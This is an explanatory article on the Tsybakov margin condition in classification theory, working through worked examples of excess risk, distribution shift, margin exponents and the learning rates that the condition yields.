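# The Tsybakov margin condition and accuracy under distribution shift

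## Background: classifiers, decision boundaries and distribution shift

The Tsybakov margin condition is an assumption in statistical learning theory that limits how often inputs fall close to a classifier's decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one answer to another. Statisticians introduced it to explain why some classification problems need much less data than others. It is also relevant to distribution shift, in which the data a classifier receives in use differ from its training or test data, because a small change can flip a prediction more easily when the input is near the boundary.

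### Labels, accuracy and the best possible rule

A binary classifier takes an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and predicts a label Y that is either 0 or 1. The input rarely determines the label, since two patients with nearly identical X-rays may differ in whether they have pneumonia. The theory therefore describes the data by the distribution of the inputs and the label probability η(x), the probability that the label is 1 given the input x.

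As an example, let x be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and let the probability that the label is 1 be η(x) = 1/2 + x/2. The label is always 0 at x = −1 and always 1 at x = 1. At x = 0 the two labels are equally likely, and at x = 0.6 the label is 1 with probability 80%.

Accuracy is the probability that the prediction equals the label, and the error rate is one minus the accuracy. A classifier that predicts 1 at x is right with probability η(x), and one that predicts 0 is right with probability 1 − η(x). The best policy is to pick the larger of the two at every input. This is the Bayes rule, h*, which predicts 1 when η(x) is at least 1/2. (At exactly 1/2 either answer is as good as the other, and authors break the tie in different ways.) Its accuracy at x is

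max(η(x), 1 − η(x)) = 1/2 + |η(x) − 1/2|.

In the example this equals 1/2 + |x|/2. Since |x| averages 1/2 over the interval, the Bayes rule is 75% accurate. No classifier can do better, however much data it learns from, because the Bayes rule's 25% error rate comes from randomness in the labels.

The Bayes rule depends only on η, but its accuracy also depends on the input distribution. If every input in the example were at x = 0, the same rule would be right half the time.

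Most trained classifiers compute a real number, the score g(x), and predict 1 when it is positive and 0 when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. The Bayes rule also has this form. Györfi (2018), in *Nonparametric Decisions*, codes the labels as −1 and 1 and obtains the Bayes rule as the sign of D(x) = 2η(x) − 1, with the boundary at D(x) = 0. In the running example, D(x) = x.

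A trained model's score need not resemble D. The scores x and 10x give identical predictions and the same boundary, yet an input at x = 0.05 scores 0.05 under one and 0.5 under the other. A score of x − 0.2 puts the boundary in the wrong place, at x = 0.2. "Near the boundary" can therefore mean that an input's label probability is close to 1/2 or that a model's score for it is close to zero, and neither implies the other. The original margin condition concerns the label probability.

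### Excess risk

The excess risk of a classifier h is its error rate minus the error rate of the Bayes rule on the same distribution. A short argument, one input at a time, gives a formula for it. Where h and h* make the same prediction, they err equally often and the difference is zero. Where they disagree, one of them errs with probability η(x) and the other with probability 1 − η(x), and h* has the smaller of the two by construction. The gap is |η(x) − (1 − η(x))|, or |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over the inputs gives

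excess risk of h = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{h(X) ≠ h*(X)} ],

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the two rules disagree and 0 otherwise. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, build their analysis of learning speed on this identity.

The weight |2η(x) − 1| is zero where both labels are equally likely and grows with the distance of η from 1/2, so a disagreement near the Bayes boundary adds little to the excess risk. Suppose that a classifier in the running example predicts 1 only when x is at least 0.2. It disagrees with the Bayes rule on the inputs between 0 and 0.2, which make up 10% of the total. Its accuracy is 74%, compared with 75% for the Bayes rule, so its excess risk is 0.01. A second classifier follows the Bayes rule except between 0.8 and 1, where it predicts 0. It also disagrees on 10% of inputs, but its excess risk is 0.09.

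For a threshold at c instead of 0, the share of disagreements is c/2 and the excess risk is c²/4. Halving c therefore halves the share of disagreements but divides the excess risk by four.

### How the data can change

The source distribution, P, is the one on which the classifier was trained or tested, and the target distribution, Q, is the one on which it is used. P and Q can differ in several ways, and the important thing in each case is which quantities stay the same.

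Inputs are displaced when each source input X moves to a new position X′, usually a nearby one, and keeps its label. For example, if someone remounts a camera slightly lower, every photograph shows the same object a few pixels higher. The label probability attached to each original case stays fixed, but the probability at a given position can change, because at x′ it becomes the average of η_P over the source inputs that moved there. If every input in the running example moves 0.1 to the right, the point where both labels are equally likely moves to 0.1.

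Reweighting, or covariate shift, changes how often each input occurs but not η. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, define it as the case where a single function η gives the label probability under both distributions. A typical example is a disease classifier that is trained on participants in a clinical study and then used on the general public, where the mix of patients is different. *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier Transfer Learning* (2017) notes that the optimal decision function is the same for source and target because η is the same.

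In posterior drift, the reverse case, the distribution of inputs stays fixed while the label probability changes from η_P to η_Q. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, give the example of crowdsourcing, where many anonymous workers and a few experts label the same kind of images with different reliability. They also give the example of a disease whose incidence in some group changes after a new treatment arrives. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018) studies the case where covariate shift and posterior drift occur together.

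Under label shift, the proportions of the two labels change, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. A clinic is still using the predictor in January, when pneumonia is much more common, but the X-rays of patients with the disease look the same as before.

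It may seem that label shift should leave η alone, but it does not. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax optimal approaches to the label shift problem*, write out η_P and η_Q in terms of the overall probability of label 1, which is π_P in the source and π_Q in the target. In the form of odds their two formulas combine into

η_Q(x) / (1 − η_Q(x)) = k · η_P(x) / (1 − η_P(x)), where k = [π_Q / (1 − π_Q)] / [π_P / (1 − π_P)].

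Label shift multiplies every input's odds of having the positive label by the same factor k. Suppose that the true prevalence of pneumonia rises from 0.1% in the source to 5% in the target. Then k is about 53, and a patient whose X-ray implied a 2% chance of pneumonia in the source has a chance of about 52% in the target, so the best prediction switches to pneumonia. X-rays typical of pneumonia also become more common, so label shift changes both the distribution of inputs and the probability of each label given the input.

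The exception is when the input determines the label completely. Then η is 0 or 1 everywhere, and multiplying the odds by k does not change it. A label shift can then also be a covariate shift, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out.

### Wasserstein distance and density ratio

Two measures of how far apart the input distributions are will matter, and they behave very differently. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (X, X′) in which X follows P and X′ follows Q. It amounts to a plan for where each portion of the source probability should go. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that any such plan requires:

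W(P, Q) = the infimum, over all couplings, of E[ d(X, X′) ].

*Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy* (2026) states a general version, which averages the p-th power of the distance and then takes the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the plain average.

Suppose that inputs can be only −0.1 or 0.1, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 under the source distribution and 0.9 and 0.1 under the target. The optimal transport plan moves a probability of 0.4 from 0.1 to −0.1, a distance of 0.2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the points were −1 and 1, with the same probabilities, it would be 0.8.

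The density ratio at x is the target density at x divided by the source density at x, or the ratio of the two probabilities when inputs take only a few values. In the two-point example, it is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at the left-hand point and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 at the right-hand point, however far apart the points are. If instead the source puts all its probability at 0 and the target puts all of its probability at 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but there is no finite density ratio at 0.01 because the source never produces that input.

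Multiplying a quantity by the density ratio and averaging over the source gives its average over the target. A standard correction for covariate shift, which Lipton and colleagues trace to Shimodaira, therefore weights each training example by its density ratio. The correction is best justified when the ratio is bounded, but the ratio can be unbounded even if source and target cover the same inputs. In a simple case of an example from Kpotufe and Martinet, the source has density |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 and the target is uniform there. The ratio is 1/(2|x|), which grows without limit as x approaches 0.

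On the real line, the Wasserstein distance is easy to compute because an optimal coupling matches quantiles, as *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) explains. The median goes to the median, and the top tenth goes to the top tenth. Let the target inputs in the running example be uniform on the narrower interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Matching quantiles then sends each x to 0.2x, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.4. The density ratio is 5 inside the narrower interval and 0 outside it.

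Neither number measures what happened to the labels, and the same change in the input distribution can arise in two ways. If each input moved and kept its label, the rule "predict 1 when x is at least 0" makes the same predictions as before on the same cases and stays 75% accurate. If instead the inputs were reweighted, with η unchanged, the only inputs left are ones whose labels are close to coin tosses, and the rule's accuracy falls to 55%.

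### Accuracy lost and accuracy that was never available

A fall from 75% to 55% looks like a failure of the classifier. Under reweighting it is nothing of the kind, since the rule is still the Bayes rule and no other rule would do better on the target. There are two questions to keep apart. How much does the accuracy of a given classifier change between source and target? And how much accuracy does it lose on the target relative to the best rule for the target? The second quantity is the excess risk on Q. An exact relation connects the two:

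fall in accuracy = fall in the best possible accuracy + rise in excess risk.

Each kind of change can occur in the running example. The classifier stays the same throughout and predicts 1 when x is at least 0. The figures follow from the definitions above.

| Target | Accuracy of the fixed classifier | Best possible accuracy | Excess risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 75% | 75% | 0 |
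| Displaced: every input moves 0.1 to the right with its label | 74.75% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Reweighted: inputs uniform from −0.2 to 0.2 | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Posterior drift: a quarter of all labels flip at random | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |
| Posterior drift: η_Q(x) = 1/2 − x/2 | 25% | 75% | 50 |
| Label shift: the share of label 1 rises from 50% to 80% | 75% | 84% | 9 |

The label-shift row is the most likely to mislead in practice. Accuracy is unchanged, so a monitoring system that tracked only accuracy would raise no alarm. But the point where η_Q equals 1/2 has moved from 0 to −0.6, and a classifier with its threshold there would be 84% accurate.

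A clinic needs the change in accuracy to judge whether a published test result will hold for its own patients. A team deciding whether to retrain needs the excess risk, since retraining cannot raise accuracy above the best possible on the target distribution. The excess risk is much harder to estimate. Anyone with enough labelled target data can estimate a classifier's accuracy by counting correct predictions, but the excess risk also depends on the best possible accuracy, which is determined by the unknown η_Q. No method of estimating that best accuracy from a sample works well for every distribution.

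## What the Tsybakov condition says about inputs near the boundary

Disagreements with the Bayes rule add little to the expected error where η(x) is close to 1/2. But they are also most likely there, because a small error in a learner's estimate of η can put it on the wrong side of 1/2. The Tsybakov condition limits how many inputs lie in this region.

### The inequality and its parts

In the form that Audibert and Tsybakov use, the condition requires constants C > 0 and α ≥ 0 such that

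P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α for every t > 0.

The left-hand side is the boundary mass F(t), with closeness to the boundary measured by label probability. At t = 0.05, it is the share of inputs for which the probability of label 1 is between 45% and 55%, excluding those at exactly 50%.

The inequality has to hold for every t, but only small values of t matter. F(t) is never more than 1, so a bound that holds up to some t* extends to all larger t if C is at least (1/t*)^α. The condition therefore requires F(t) to fall to zero at least as fast as t^α as t shrinks. Halving t halves the bound when α = 1 and quarters it when α = 2. A distribution that satisfies the condition with one exponent also satisfies it with every smaller one, possibly with a different C, so the margin exponent usually means the largest one that works.

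The strict inequality 0 < |η(X) − 1/2| excludes ties, the inputs at which both labels are equally likely, so that disagreeing with the Bayes classifier adds no excess risk. Suppose that half of all inputs are ties and that the input determines the label for the rest. If ties counted, the left-hand side would be at least 1/2 for every t, and no positive α would work. With ties excluded, it is zero for every t below 1/2, and the problem counts as easy because a learner only has to get the deterministic half right. Excluding ties makes sense for studying excess risk, but it makes less sense for estimating how many predictions might flip, because any prediction on the tied half could flip.

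When α = 0, the inequality becomes F(t) ≤ C, which holds for every distribution if C ≥ 1. Audibert and Tsybakov include this case only to simplify notation.

At the other extreme, they define α = ∞ separately, since t^∞ is not a useful bound. It means that there is some t₀ > 0 with

P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t₀) = 0.

Apart from ties, every label probability is then more than t₀ away from 1/2. When η is bounded away from 1/2 at every input, Yan's *Fast rate under margin condition* calls this Massart's noise condition, and it is also called a hard margin. Labels can still be very noisy. If η is 0.4 on half of the inputs and 0.6 on the other half, the condition holds with t₀ = 0.09, and the Bayes rule is only 60% accurate.

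### The shape of η and the density of inputs

In the running example, x is uniform from −1 to 1 and η(x) = 1/2 + x/2. The distance |η(x) − 1/2| is |x|/2, which is at most t when |x| is at most 2t. Those inputs have probability 2t for t up to 1/2, so the condition holds with α = 1 and C = 2.

Suppose η is flatter around its crossing point, with η(x) = 1/2 + x³/2. Then η(x) is within t of 1/2 when |x| ≤ (2t)^(1/3), so F(t) = (2t)^(1/3), which gives α = 1/3 and C = 2^(1/3), about 1.26. At t = 0.05 the boundary mass is 46%, compared with 10% in the running example.

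For a steeper crossing, let η(x) be 1/2 + √x/2 to the right of 0 and 1/2 − √|x|/2 to the left. Then |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t means |x| ≤ 4t², so F(t) = 4t², α = 2 and C = 4. Only 1% of inputs have a label probability within 0.05 of 1/2. The Bayes rule is the same in all of these examples.

In *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, Tsybakov (2004) shows that if X is one-dimensional with a bounded density and the boundary is the single point 0, then η(x) − 1/2 behaves like x^(1/α) near 0. When α is near 0, η has a plateau at 1/2, and when α = ∞, it jumps across 1/2. He describes α = 1 as a typical intermediate case.

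The connection between flatness and the exponent is as old as the condition. Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, considered two samples, one from a density f and one from a density g, and asked how fast a learner can find the region where f is at least as large as g. They assumed that the set where |f − g| ≤ t has a size of at most a constant times t^α, for small t. If the two labels are equally common and p is the density of the inputs, then

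f(x) − g(x) = 4 p(x) (η(x) − 1/2),

so their condition and the later one have the same exponent wherever p is bounded and stays away from zero. They also show how to calculate α from derivatives. If the first j derivatives of f − g vanish on the boundary and some derivative of order j + 1 does not, then α = 1/(j + 1). The cubic example, in which the first two derivatives of η vanish at 0, fits this rule. They suggest that the most interesting case may be j = 0, where α = 1.

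The exponent α depends on the density of inputs near the boundary as much as on the shape of η. If η(x) = 1/2 + x/2 as before, but x has density |x| instead of a uniform one, inputs are rare near 0. The probability that |x| is at most s is then s², so F(t) = 4t² and α = 2. A density of 1/(4√|x|), which concentrates inputs near 0, gives F(t) = √(2t) and α = 1/2. More generally, if |η(x) − 1/2| = |x|^m/2 and the probability that |x| ≤ s is s^b, then α = b/m. The value of α alone therefore does not determine whether η is steep near the boundary or inputs are rare there. Covariate shift can also change α, even though η stays the same.

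### From boundary mass to disagreements with the Bayes rule

The main assumption in Tsybakov's 2004 paper is a different inequality, which relates a classifier's excess risk to how often the classifier disagrees with the Bayes rule. He derives this inequality from the bound on boundary mass in a few lines.

Let q be the probability that a classifier h disagrees with h* on an input that is not a tie. Pick any t > 0. Disagreements within t of 1/2 have a total probability of at most C t^α, because there are no more inputs than that in the region. The others have a probability of at least q − C t^α, and each costs more than 2t. Hence

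excess risk of h ≥ 2t (q − C t^α).

Since t was arbitrary, we can choose the value that makes the right-hand side largest, which is t = [q / ((1 + α)C)]^(1/α). Substituting it gives

excess risk of h ≥ c₀ q^((1+α)/α), where c₀ = 2α (1 + α)^(−(1+α)/α) C^(−1/α).

Solving for q puts this in the form that is most useful later:

q ≤ (excess risk of h / c₀)^(α/(1+α)).

A classifier with a small excess risk must therefore agree with the Bayes rule on most inputs, and this guarantee gets stronger as α increases. When α = 0, the exponent is 0 and the bound is trivial. Under a hard margin, disagreeing with the Bayes rule on an input raises the probability of error there by more than 2t₀, so the probability of disagreement q is at most the excess risk divided by 2t₀.

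In the running example c₀ is 1/4, so q is at most twice the square root of the excess risk. In *Beyond Tsybakov*, Mohri and Zhong (2025) obtain a better constant by counting each disagreement's actual contribution to the excess risk instead of a flat 2t. This gives q ≤ √(2 × excess risk), which is the best possible bound here because a classifier that is wrong exactly where |x| ≤ s attains it, with disagreement on a share s of inputs and an excess risk of s²/2.

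The converse also holds. If every classifier satisfies q ≤ K × (excess risk)^(α/(1+α)) for some constant K, then so does the classifier that disagrees with h* on every input with 0 < |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t and agrees with it elsewhere. Its q is F(t), and its excess risk is at most 2t F(t). Solving for F(t) gives F(t) ≤ K^(1+α) (2t)^α, which is the original condition with a new constant. The two forms are therefore equivalent, provided the second holds for all classifiers, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce.

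The table lists the examples in which x is uniform from −1 to 1. Its last column gives the largest share of inputs on which a classifier with excess risk of 0.01 can disagree with the Bayes rule.

| Label probability η(x) | α | C | Inputs with η within 0.05 of 1/2 | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + x³/2 | 1/3 | 1.26 | 46% | 45% |
| 1/2 + x/2 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 14% |
| 1/2 ± √\|x\|/2, with the sign of x | 2 | 4 | 1% | 6% |
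| 0.2 left of 0 and 0.8 right of 0 | ∞ | none | 0% | 1.7% |

In the cubic example, a classifier within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy may still differ from the Bayes rule on almost half of the inputs, so we can infer little about which predictions it makes from its excess risk alone.

Papers express the exponent in several ways. Tsybakov's margin parameter is κ = (1 + α)/α, the power of q in the lower bound on the excess risk. It decreases as α increases. The hard margin is κ = 1, α = 1 gives κ = 2, and κ grows without limit as the assumption weakens. Other authors, including Mohri and Zhong and Yan, use the exponent in the bound on q, which is a = α/(1 + α) = 1/κ. Since α = a/(1 − a), they write the bound on boundary mass as a constant times t^(a/(1−a)). They use the letter α for a, so the running example has an exponent of 1 in Audibert and Tsybakov's convention and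 1/2 in theirs.

Some papers also measure the margin by |2η − 1|, which is twice |η − 1/2|. The exponent stays the same, but a constant B in their convention becomes C = 2^α B. Tsybakov's 2004 version counts ties and requires the bound only for t up to some t*. Counting ties makes the condition stronger, because ties must then have probability zero when α > 0.

### How smoothness limits α

A very smooth η is usually incompatible with a very large α. A smooth η changes gradually near 1/2, so it is close to 1/2 over some region, and a large α limits how many inputs can lie in that region.

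Smoothness here means the Hölder exponent β. For β up to 1, the Hölder condition is |η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖^β for some constant L, and β = 1 gives the Lipschitz condition. For larger β, η must have derivatives, and the condition compares η(x) with the Taylor polynomial of η around x′ instead of with the constant η(x′).

In one dimension, the limit on α follows from considering a point inside the support where η passes through 1/2. All inputs within a distance s of this point have |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ L s^β. If the density of inputs is bounded below, these inputs have a total probability of at least a constant times s. Substituting t = L s^β shows that F(t) is at least a constant times t^(1/β) for small t, so α can be at most 1/β. The limit is 1 when β = 1, and making η smoother than Lipschitz does not raise it.

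Audibert and Tsybakov state the result for any number of dimensions under the strong density assumption, which requires that the density of inputs lie between two positive constants on its support and that the support have no spikes that become ever thinner. If α · min(1, β) is greater than 1, then η cannot cross 1/2 in the interior of the support, meaning that no interior point has both inputs with η < 1/2 and inputs with η > 1/2 arbitrarily close to it. The square-root example has β = 1/2 and α = 2, so the product is 1, exactly at the limit. The product is also 1 in the running example, where α = 1 and η can be arbitrarily smooth.

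There are ways around the limit, but each has a drawback. One is for η to touch 1/2 without crossing it. Audibert and Tsybakov take inputs uniform on a ball in d dimensions and η(x) = 1/2 − c‖x‖². The inputs with |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t form a smaller ball whose volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so α = d/2, which exceeds 1 when d ≥ 3. But the Bayes rule predicts 0 everywhere except possibly at the centre of the ball, so there is no boundary between two regions to find.

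Another way is to drop the lower bound on the density. In the example with density |x|, η is smooth and α = 2 because inputs become rarer near the crossing. The extreme case is a hard margin, where a continuous η can have α = ∞ if a corridor without inputs separates the region where η is above 1/2 from the region where it is below. Audibert and Tsybakov show that such a corridor is sufficient for some Hölder smoothness and believe it is close to necessary.

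Assuming α > 1 together with a Lipschitz η and an ordinary boundary amounts to assuming that few inputs fall near that boundary. This may be plausible for photographs of cats and dogs, but it is much less plausible for a medical test where patients range continuously from healthy to ill.

### Scores, distances and the margins of support vector machines

The word "margin" has at least three other meanings in machine learning, and an estimate or assumption about one kind of margin does not apply to another.

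Nobody observes η directly, and Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, warn that a low probability of landing near the decision boundary could be difficult to verify on a real dataset. A trained model's score, on the other hand, is available for every input. This makes it tempting to write the inequality with the score instead:

P(|g(X)| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α.

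A histogram of scores is enough to check this inequality approximately. But α and C now describe the model, whose scores may not match the true uncertainty in the labels.

A logistic model with the score g(x) = 100x, applied to the running example, assigns label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g)). At x = 0.05 this is 99.3%, but the true probability is 52.5%. The model is at least 99% confident on about 95% of inputs, but it is right on only about 76% of those. The score satisfies the inequality with α = 1 and C = 0.01, while the constant for η is 2, so using the score in place of η would make it seem that almost no inputs lie near the boundary.

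A model's scores can also be close to the boundary when η is far from 1/2. Let η be 0.05 to the left of 0 and 0.95 to the right, and let the score be g(x) = x/10. The model's probabilities all lie between 47.5% and 52.5%, which suggests accuracy near chance, but its predictions match the Bayes rule and are 95% accurate. η has a hard margin, while the score has α = 1 and C = 10.

The exponent of a score g is partly a matter of convention, since replacing g by g³ divides α by three without changing any prediction. In contrast, the data distribution determines the exponent for η.

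Even if a model is calibrated, the share of inputs to which it assigns a probability near 1/2 can differ from the share for which η is near 1/2. A model is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 70%, about 70% have label 1, and likewise for other values. In the running example, half of all labels are 1, so a model that outputs 50% for every input is calibrated, but η is within 0.05 of 1/2 for only a tenth of inputs.

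The margin condition limits how often a model disagrees with the Bayes rule if the model's probability is within ε of η(x) at every input. Where their predictions differ, the two probabilities are on opposite sides of 1/2, so η(x) must be within ε of 1/2. Audibert and Tsybakov conclude that such disagreements, ties aside, have a probability of at most C ε^α. In the running example, probabilities within 0.05 of η(x) at every input guarantee agreement with the Bayes rule on at least 90% of inputs.

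The probability of inputs near the boundary does not determine α. In all four rows of the table above, the boundary is at x = 0 and the probability of being within s of it is s, yet α ranges from 1/3 to ∞. If η is smooth with constant L and exponent β up to 1, an input within s of the boundary has η within L s^β of 1/2. The Tsybakov condition then limits the probability of such inputs to C L^α s^(αβ), provided that ties have probability zero. Using the probability of inputs near the boundary to bound the probability that η is near 1/2 requires η to move away from 1/2 at some minimum rate as distance from the boundary grows. Mammen and Tsybakov mention an interpretation of this kind, in which f − g is of the order of the distance to the boundary raised to the power 1/α.

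Geometric noise conditions and some refined margin conditions limit the probability close to the boundary after weighting each input by |2η(x) − 1|. Inputs near the boundary therefore count for little if their labels are close to coin tosses. The weighted mass within s of the boundary is s⁴/4 for the cubic η, s²/2 for the linear one and 0.6s for the jump. For small s, the weighting can thus reverse the order of the examples, making the jump the worst of these cases although it is the best under Tsybakov's condition.

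Tsybakov's assumption is a condition on the joint distribution of X and Y, and he distinguishes it from margins that depend on the data. One such margin is the gap between the boundary and the nearest training points, which a support vector machine in its simplest form makes as wide as possible. This gap also depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying every coordinate by ten makes the gap ten times as wide but doesn't change the distribution of η(X), so α and C stay the same. A large sample from the running example will almost certainly have both labels on both sides of 0, so no threshold separates them and there is no gap, although α = 1. A small sample can have a gap whatever α is, because there is always one between two training points with different labels.

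### More than two labels, and a condition that depends on the model

With three or more labels, closeness to 1/2 is no longer the right measure. The Bayes rule predicts the most likely label, and the decision is close when the runner-up is almost as likely. The multiclass version therefore uses

γ(x) = probability of the most likely label − probability of the second most likely label,

and requires P(γ(X) ≤ t) ≤ B t^α, in the convention for α used here. Label probabilities of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22 give a gap of 0.02 and a close decision. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 give a gap of 0.15, even though no label reaches 1/2. With two labels γ(x) is just |2η(x) − 1|.

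Mohri and Zhong, who state this version, argue that it can be too pessimistic. It counts every close decision, including those that all of the classifiers under consideration get right. Their alternative, Model Margin Noise, starts from the probability of the Bayes rule's label minus the probability of the label that a particular classifier h predicts:

μ(h, x) = P(Y = h*(x) | x) − P(Y = h(x) | x).

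μ(h, x) is zero wherever h predicts a most likely label. The condition requires that P(0 < μ(h, X) ≤ t) ≤ B t^α for every t > 0 and every h in the class H from which the learner chooses. Tsybakov's condition implies this one, because wherever h disagrees with the Bayes rule, it picks at best the second most likely label, so μ(h, x) is at least γ(x). Mohri and Zhong show that the weaker condition still yields the bound on disagreements for classifiers in H. They use it to bound a classifier's excess risk by its excess on the losses that training minimises, such as the logistic loss. The exponents are the same as under Tsybakov's condition.

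To show that Model Margin Noise can hold where Tsybakov's condition fails, they let x be uniform from 0 to 1 and η(x) = 1/2 + c x^m, with c between 0 and 1/2. The Bayes rule always predicts 1. Since γ(x) = 2c x^m, the probability that γ(X) ≤ t is (t/(2c))^(1/m), and Tsybakov's condition fails for every exponent above 1/m. If H contains only the Bayes rule, μ is zero everywhere and Model Margin Noise holds with any exponent.

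This example proves the point, but it is limited. Tsybakov's condition still holds with α = 1/m and fails only for larger exponents, and a learner with one classifier to choose from has nothing to learn. A slightly richer class also proves the point. Let H contain the Bayes rule and every rule that predicts 1 up to some threshold s ≥ 1/2 and 0 beyond it. These rules are all correct on inputs below 1/2, where the close decisions are. They can err only where γ(x) ≥ 2c/2^m, so Model Margin Noise holds with a hard margin even when m is large.

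Most classes that people use in practice are not like this. If H contains a linear classifier or a neural network, it normally also contains the one with the opposite predictions, which results from reversing the sign of the last layer's weights. Take any such pair. At each input that is not a tie, exactly one of the two contradicts the Bayes rule, and its μ there equals |2η(x) − 1|. Adding the two bounds gives

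P(0 < |2η(X) − 1| ≤ t) ≤ 2B t^α,

which is Tsybakov's condition, without ties, with the same exponent. The argument extends to n labels if H stays the same when its outputs trade places, and the constant is then nB. For Model Margin Noise to be a real relaxation, then, something must rule out the mirror images of good classifiers, such as prior knowledge that risk rises with age or a restriction to classifiers close to one that already works.

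## How little mass near the boundary speeds up learning

Statisticians first used the margin condition in a setting without shift, where a learner trains on n labelled examples from P and predicts the labels of new inputs from P. The main question is how fast the excess risk falls as n grows.

A plug-in classifier is the simplest learner to analyse. It computes an estimate η̂ of the label probability and predicts 1 where η̂(x) is at least 1/2. A wrong prediction at x costs |2η(x) − 1|, and it can happen only if η̂(x) is off by at least |η(x) − 1/2|. Hence

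excess risk ≤ 2 E|η̂(X) − η(X)|.

This bound is usually loose because it counts estimation errors at every input, including errors that leave the prediction unchanged. In the running example, if η̂ is off by 0.05 everywhere, the bound is 0.1. But the classifier can differ from the optimal one only where |x| ≤ 0.1, so its excess risk is at most 0.005.

### Splitting the inputs at a distance δ

Audibert and Tsybakov get a tighter bound by picking a δ > 0 and treating the inputs with η(x) within δ of 1/2 separately from the rest.

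In the near part, each mistake has an excess risk of at most 2δ, and mistakes on ties have none. The margin condition limits the share of other inputs there to Cδ^α. Even if the classifier gets every one of them wrong, the near part adds at most 2Cδ^(1+α) to the total excess risk.

In the far part, a mistake requires η̂(x) to be off by more than δ. Together this gives

excess risk ≤ 2Cδ^(1+α) + 2 E[ |η̂(X) − η(X)| · 1{|η̂(X) − η(X)| > δ} ].

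A smaller δ shrinks the first term but makes the second larger, so the best choice balances the two.

If η̂ is within ε of η at every input, then setting δ = ε makes the second term zero, and the excess risk is at most 2Cε^(1+α). One factor of ε appears because each mistake adds little to the excess risk, and the factor ε^α appears because mistakes are possible on only a small share of inputs. In the running example the bound is 4ε², or 0.01 for ε = 0.05. Without the margin condition, α is 0 and the bound shrinks only in proportion to ε.

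### From the split to a rate

An estimate from random data will sometimes be far off at some inputs, so the second term needs a bound on how often this happens. Audibert and Tsybakov assume that at almost every x

P( |η̂(x) − η(x)| ≥ δ ) ≤ C₁ exp(−C₂ a_n δ²),

where the probability is over the training sample and a_n grows with n. The average of m independent labels with the same η satisfies a bound of this form with a_n = m, so a_n is roughly the number of examples that help to estimate η at a single point.

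They then slice the far part into shells. Shell j contains the inputs for which |η(x) − 1/2| is between 2^(j−1)δ and 2^jδ. Three factors limit what it adds to the excess risk:

- a mistake costs at most 2 · 2^jδ;
- the shell contains at most a share C(2^jδ)^α of the inputs;
- the chance of a mistake at any one of them is at most C₁ exp(−C₂ a_n (2^(j−1)δ)²).

From one shell to the next the first two factors together grow by 2^(1+α), but the third falls much faster. With δ = a_n^(−1/2), the exponent in the third factor becomes −C₂ 4^(j−1), which no longer depends on n. For α = 1 and C₁ = C₂ = 1, the first three shells add at most 1.47, 0.29 and 0.000007 times the bound on the near part. The sum over all shells is therefore a constant multiple of δ^(1+α), and

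excess risk ≤ constant · a_n^(−(1+α)/2).

We need the exponential bound to get this exponent. If we know only the average squared error of η̂, the same kind of argument gives an exponent 2/(2+α) times as large, which is a third smaller when α = 1.

It remains to find a_n. Let d be the dimension, the number of coordinates of an input, and let η have Hölder smoothness β. Audibert and Tsybakov use a local polynomial estimator, which fits a polynomial to the labels of the training examples within about a distance h of x and takes its value at x as η̂(x). The fit draws on about n·h^d examples and has a systematic error of order h^β. Setting h = n^(−1/(2β+d)) makes the systematic error and the random error equally large, and a_n is then n^(2β/(2β+d)). The resulting bound is

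excess risk ≤ constant · n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

With n = 10,000, d = 2 and β = 1, h is 0.1 and a_n is 100. Ignoring constants, the excess risk is of order 0.1 when α = 0 and 0.01 when α = 1. If d is 10 instead, a_n is less than 5, and even 10,000 examples give only a very rough estimate of η at any one point.

The result relies on the strong density assumption, which bounds the density from below so that every input has enough training examples near it. Under the same assumptions, no classifier has a better worst-case rate when αβ ≤ d, so this is the minimax rate in that range.

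Without the lower bound on the density, the minimax exponent falls to β(1+α)/((2+α)β + d), which is always less than 1. Inputs near the boundary may then be rare, which raises α but also leaves the learner with few examples there. In the running example, a density of |x| in one dimension gives α = 2. For β = 1, the guaranteed exponent is then 3/5, whereas it would be 1 if the strong density assumption held.

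### Choosing among candidate boundaries

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses from a class of candidate classifiers one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample, without estimating η. How fast it learns therefore depends on the complexity of the class. To measure this complexity, the distance between two classifiers is defined as the probability that they disagree. The parameter ρ limits how fast the number of balls needed to cover the class grows as their radius ε shrinks: the logarithm of that number is at most a constant times ε^(−ρ). Classes with smoother boundaries have a smaller ρ.

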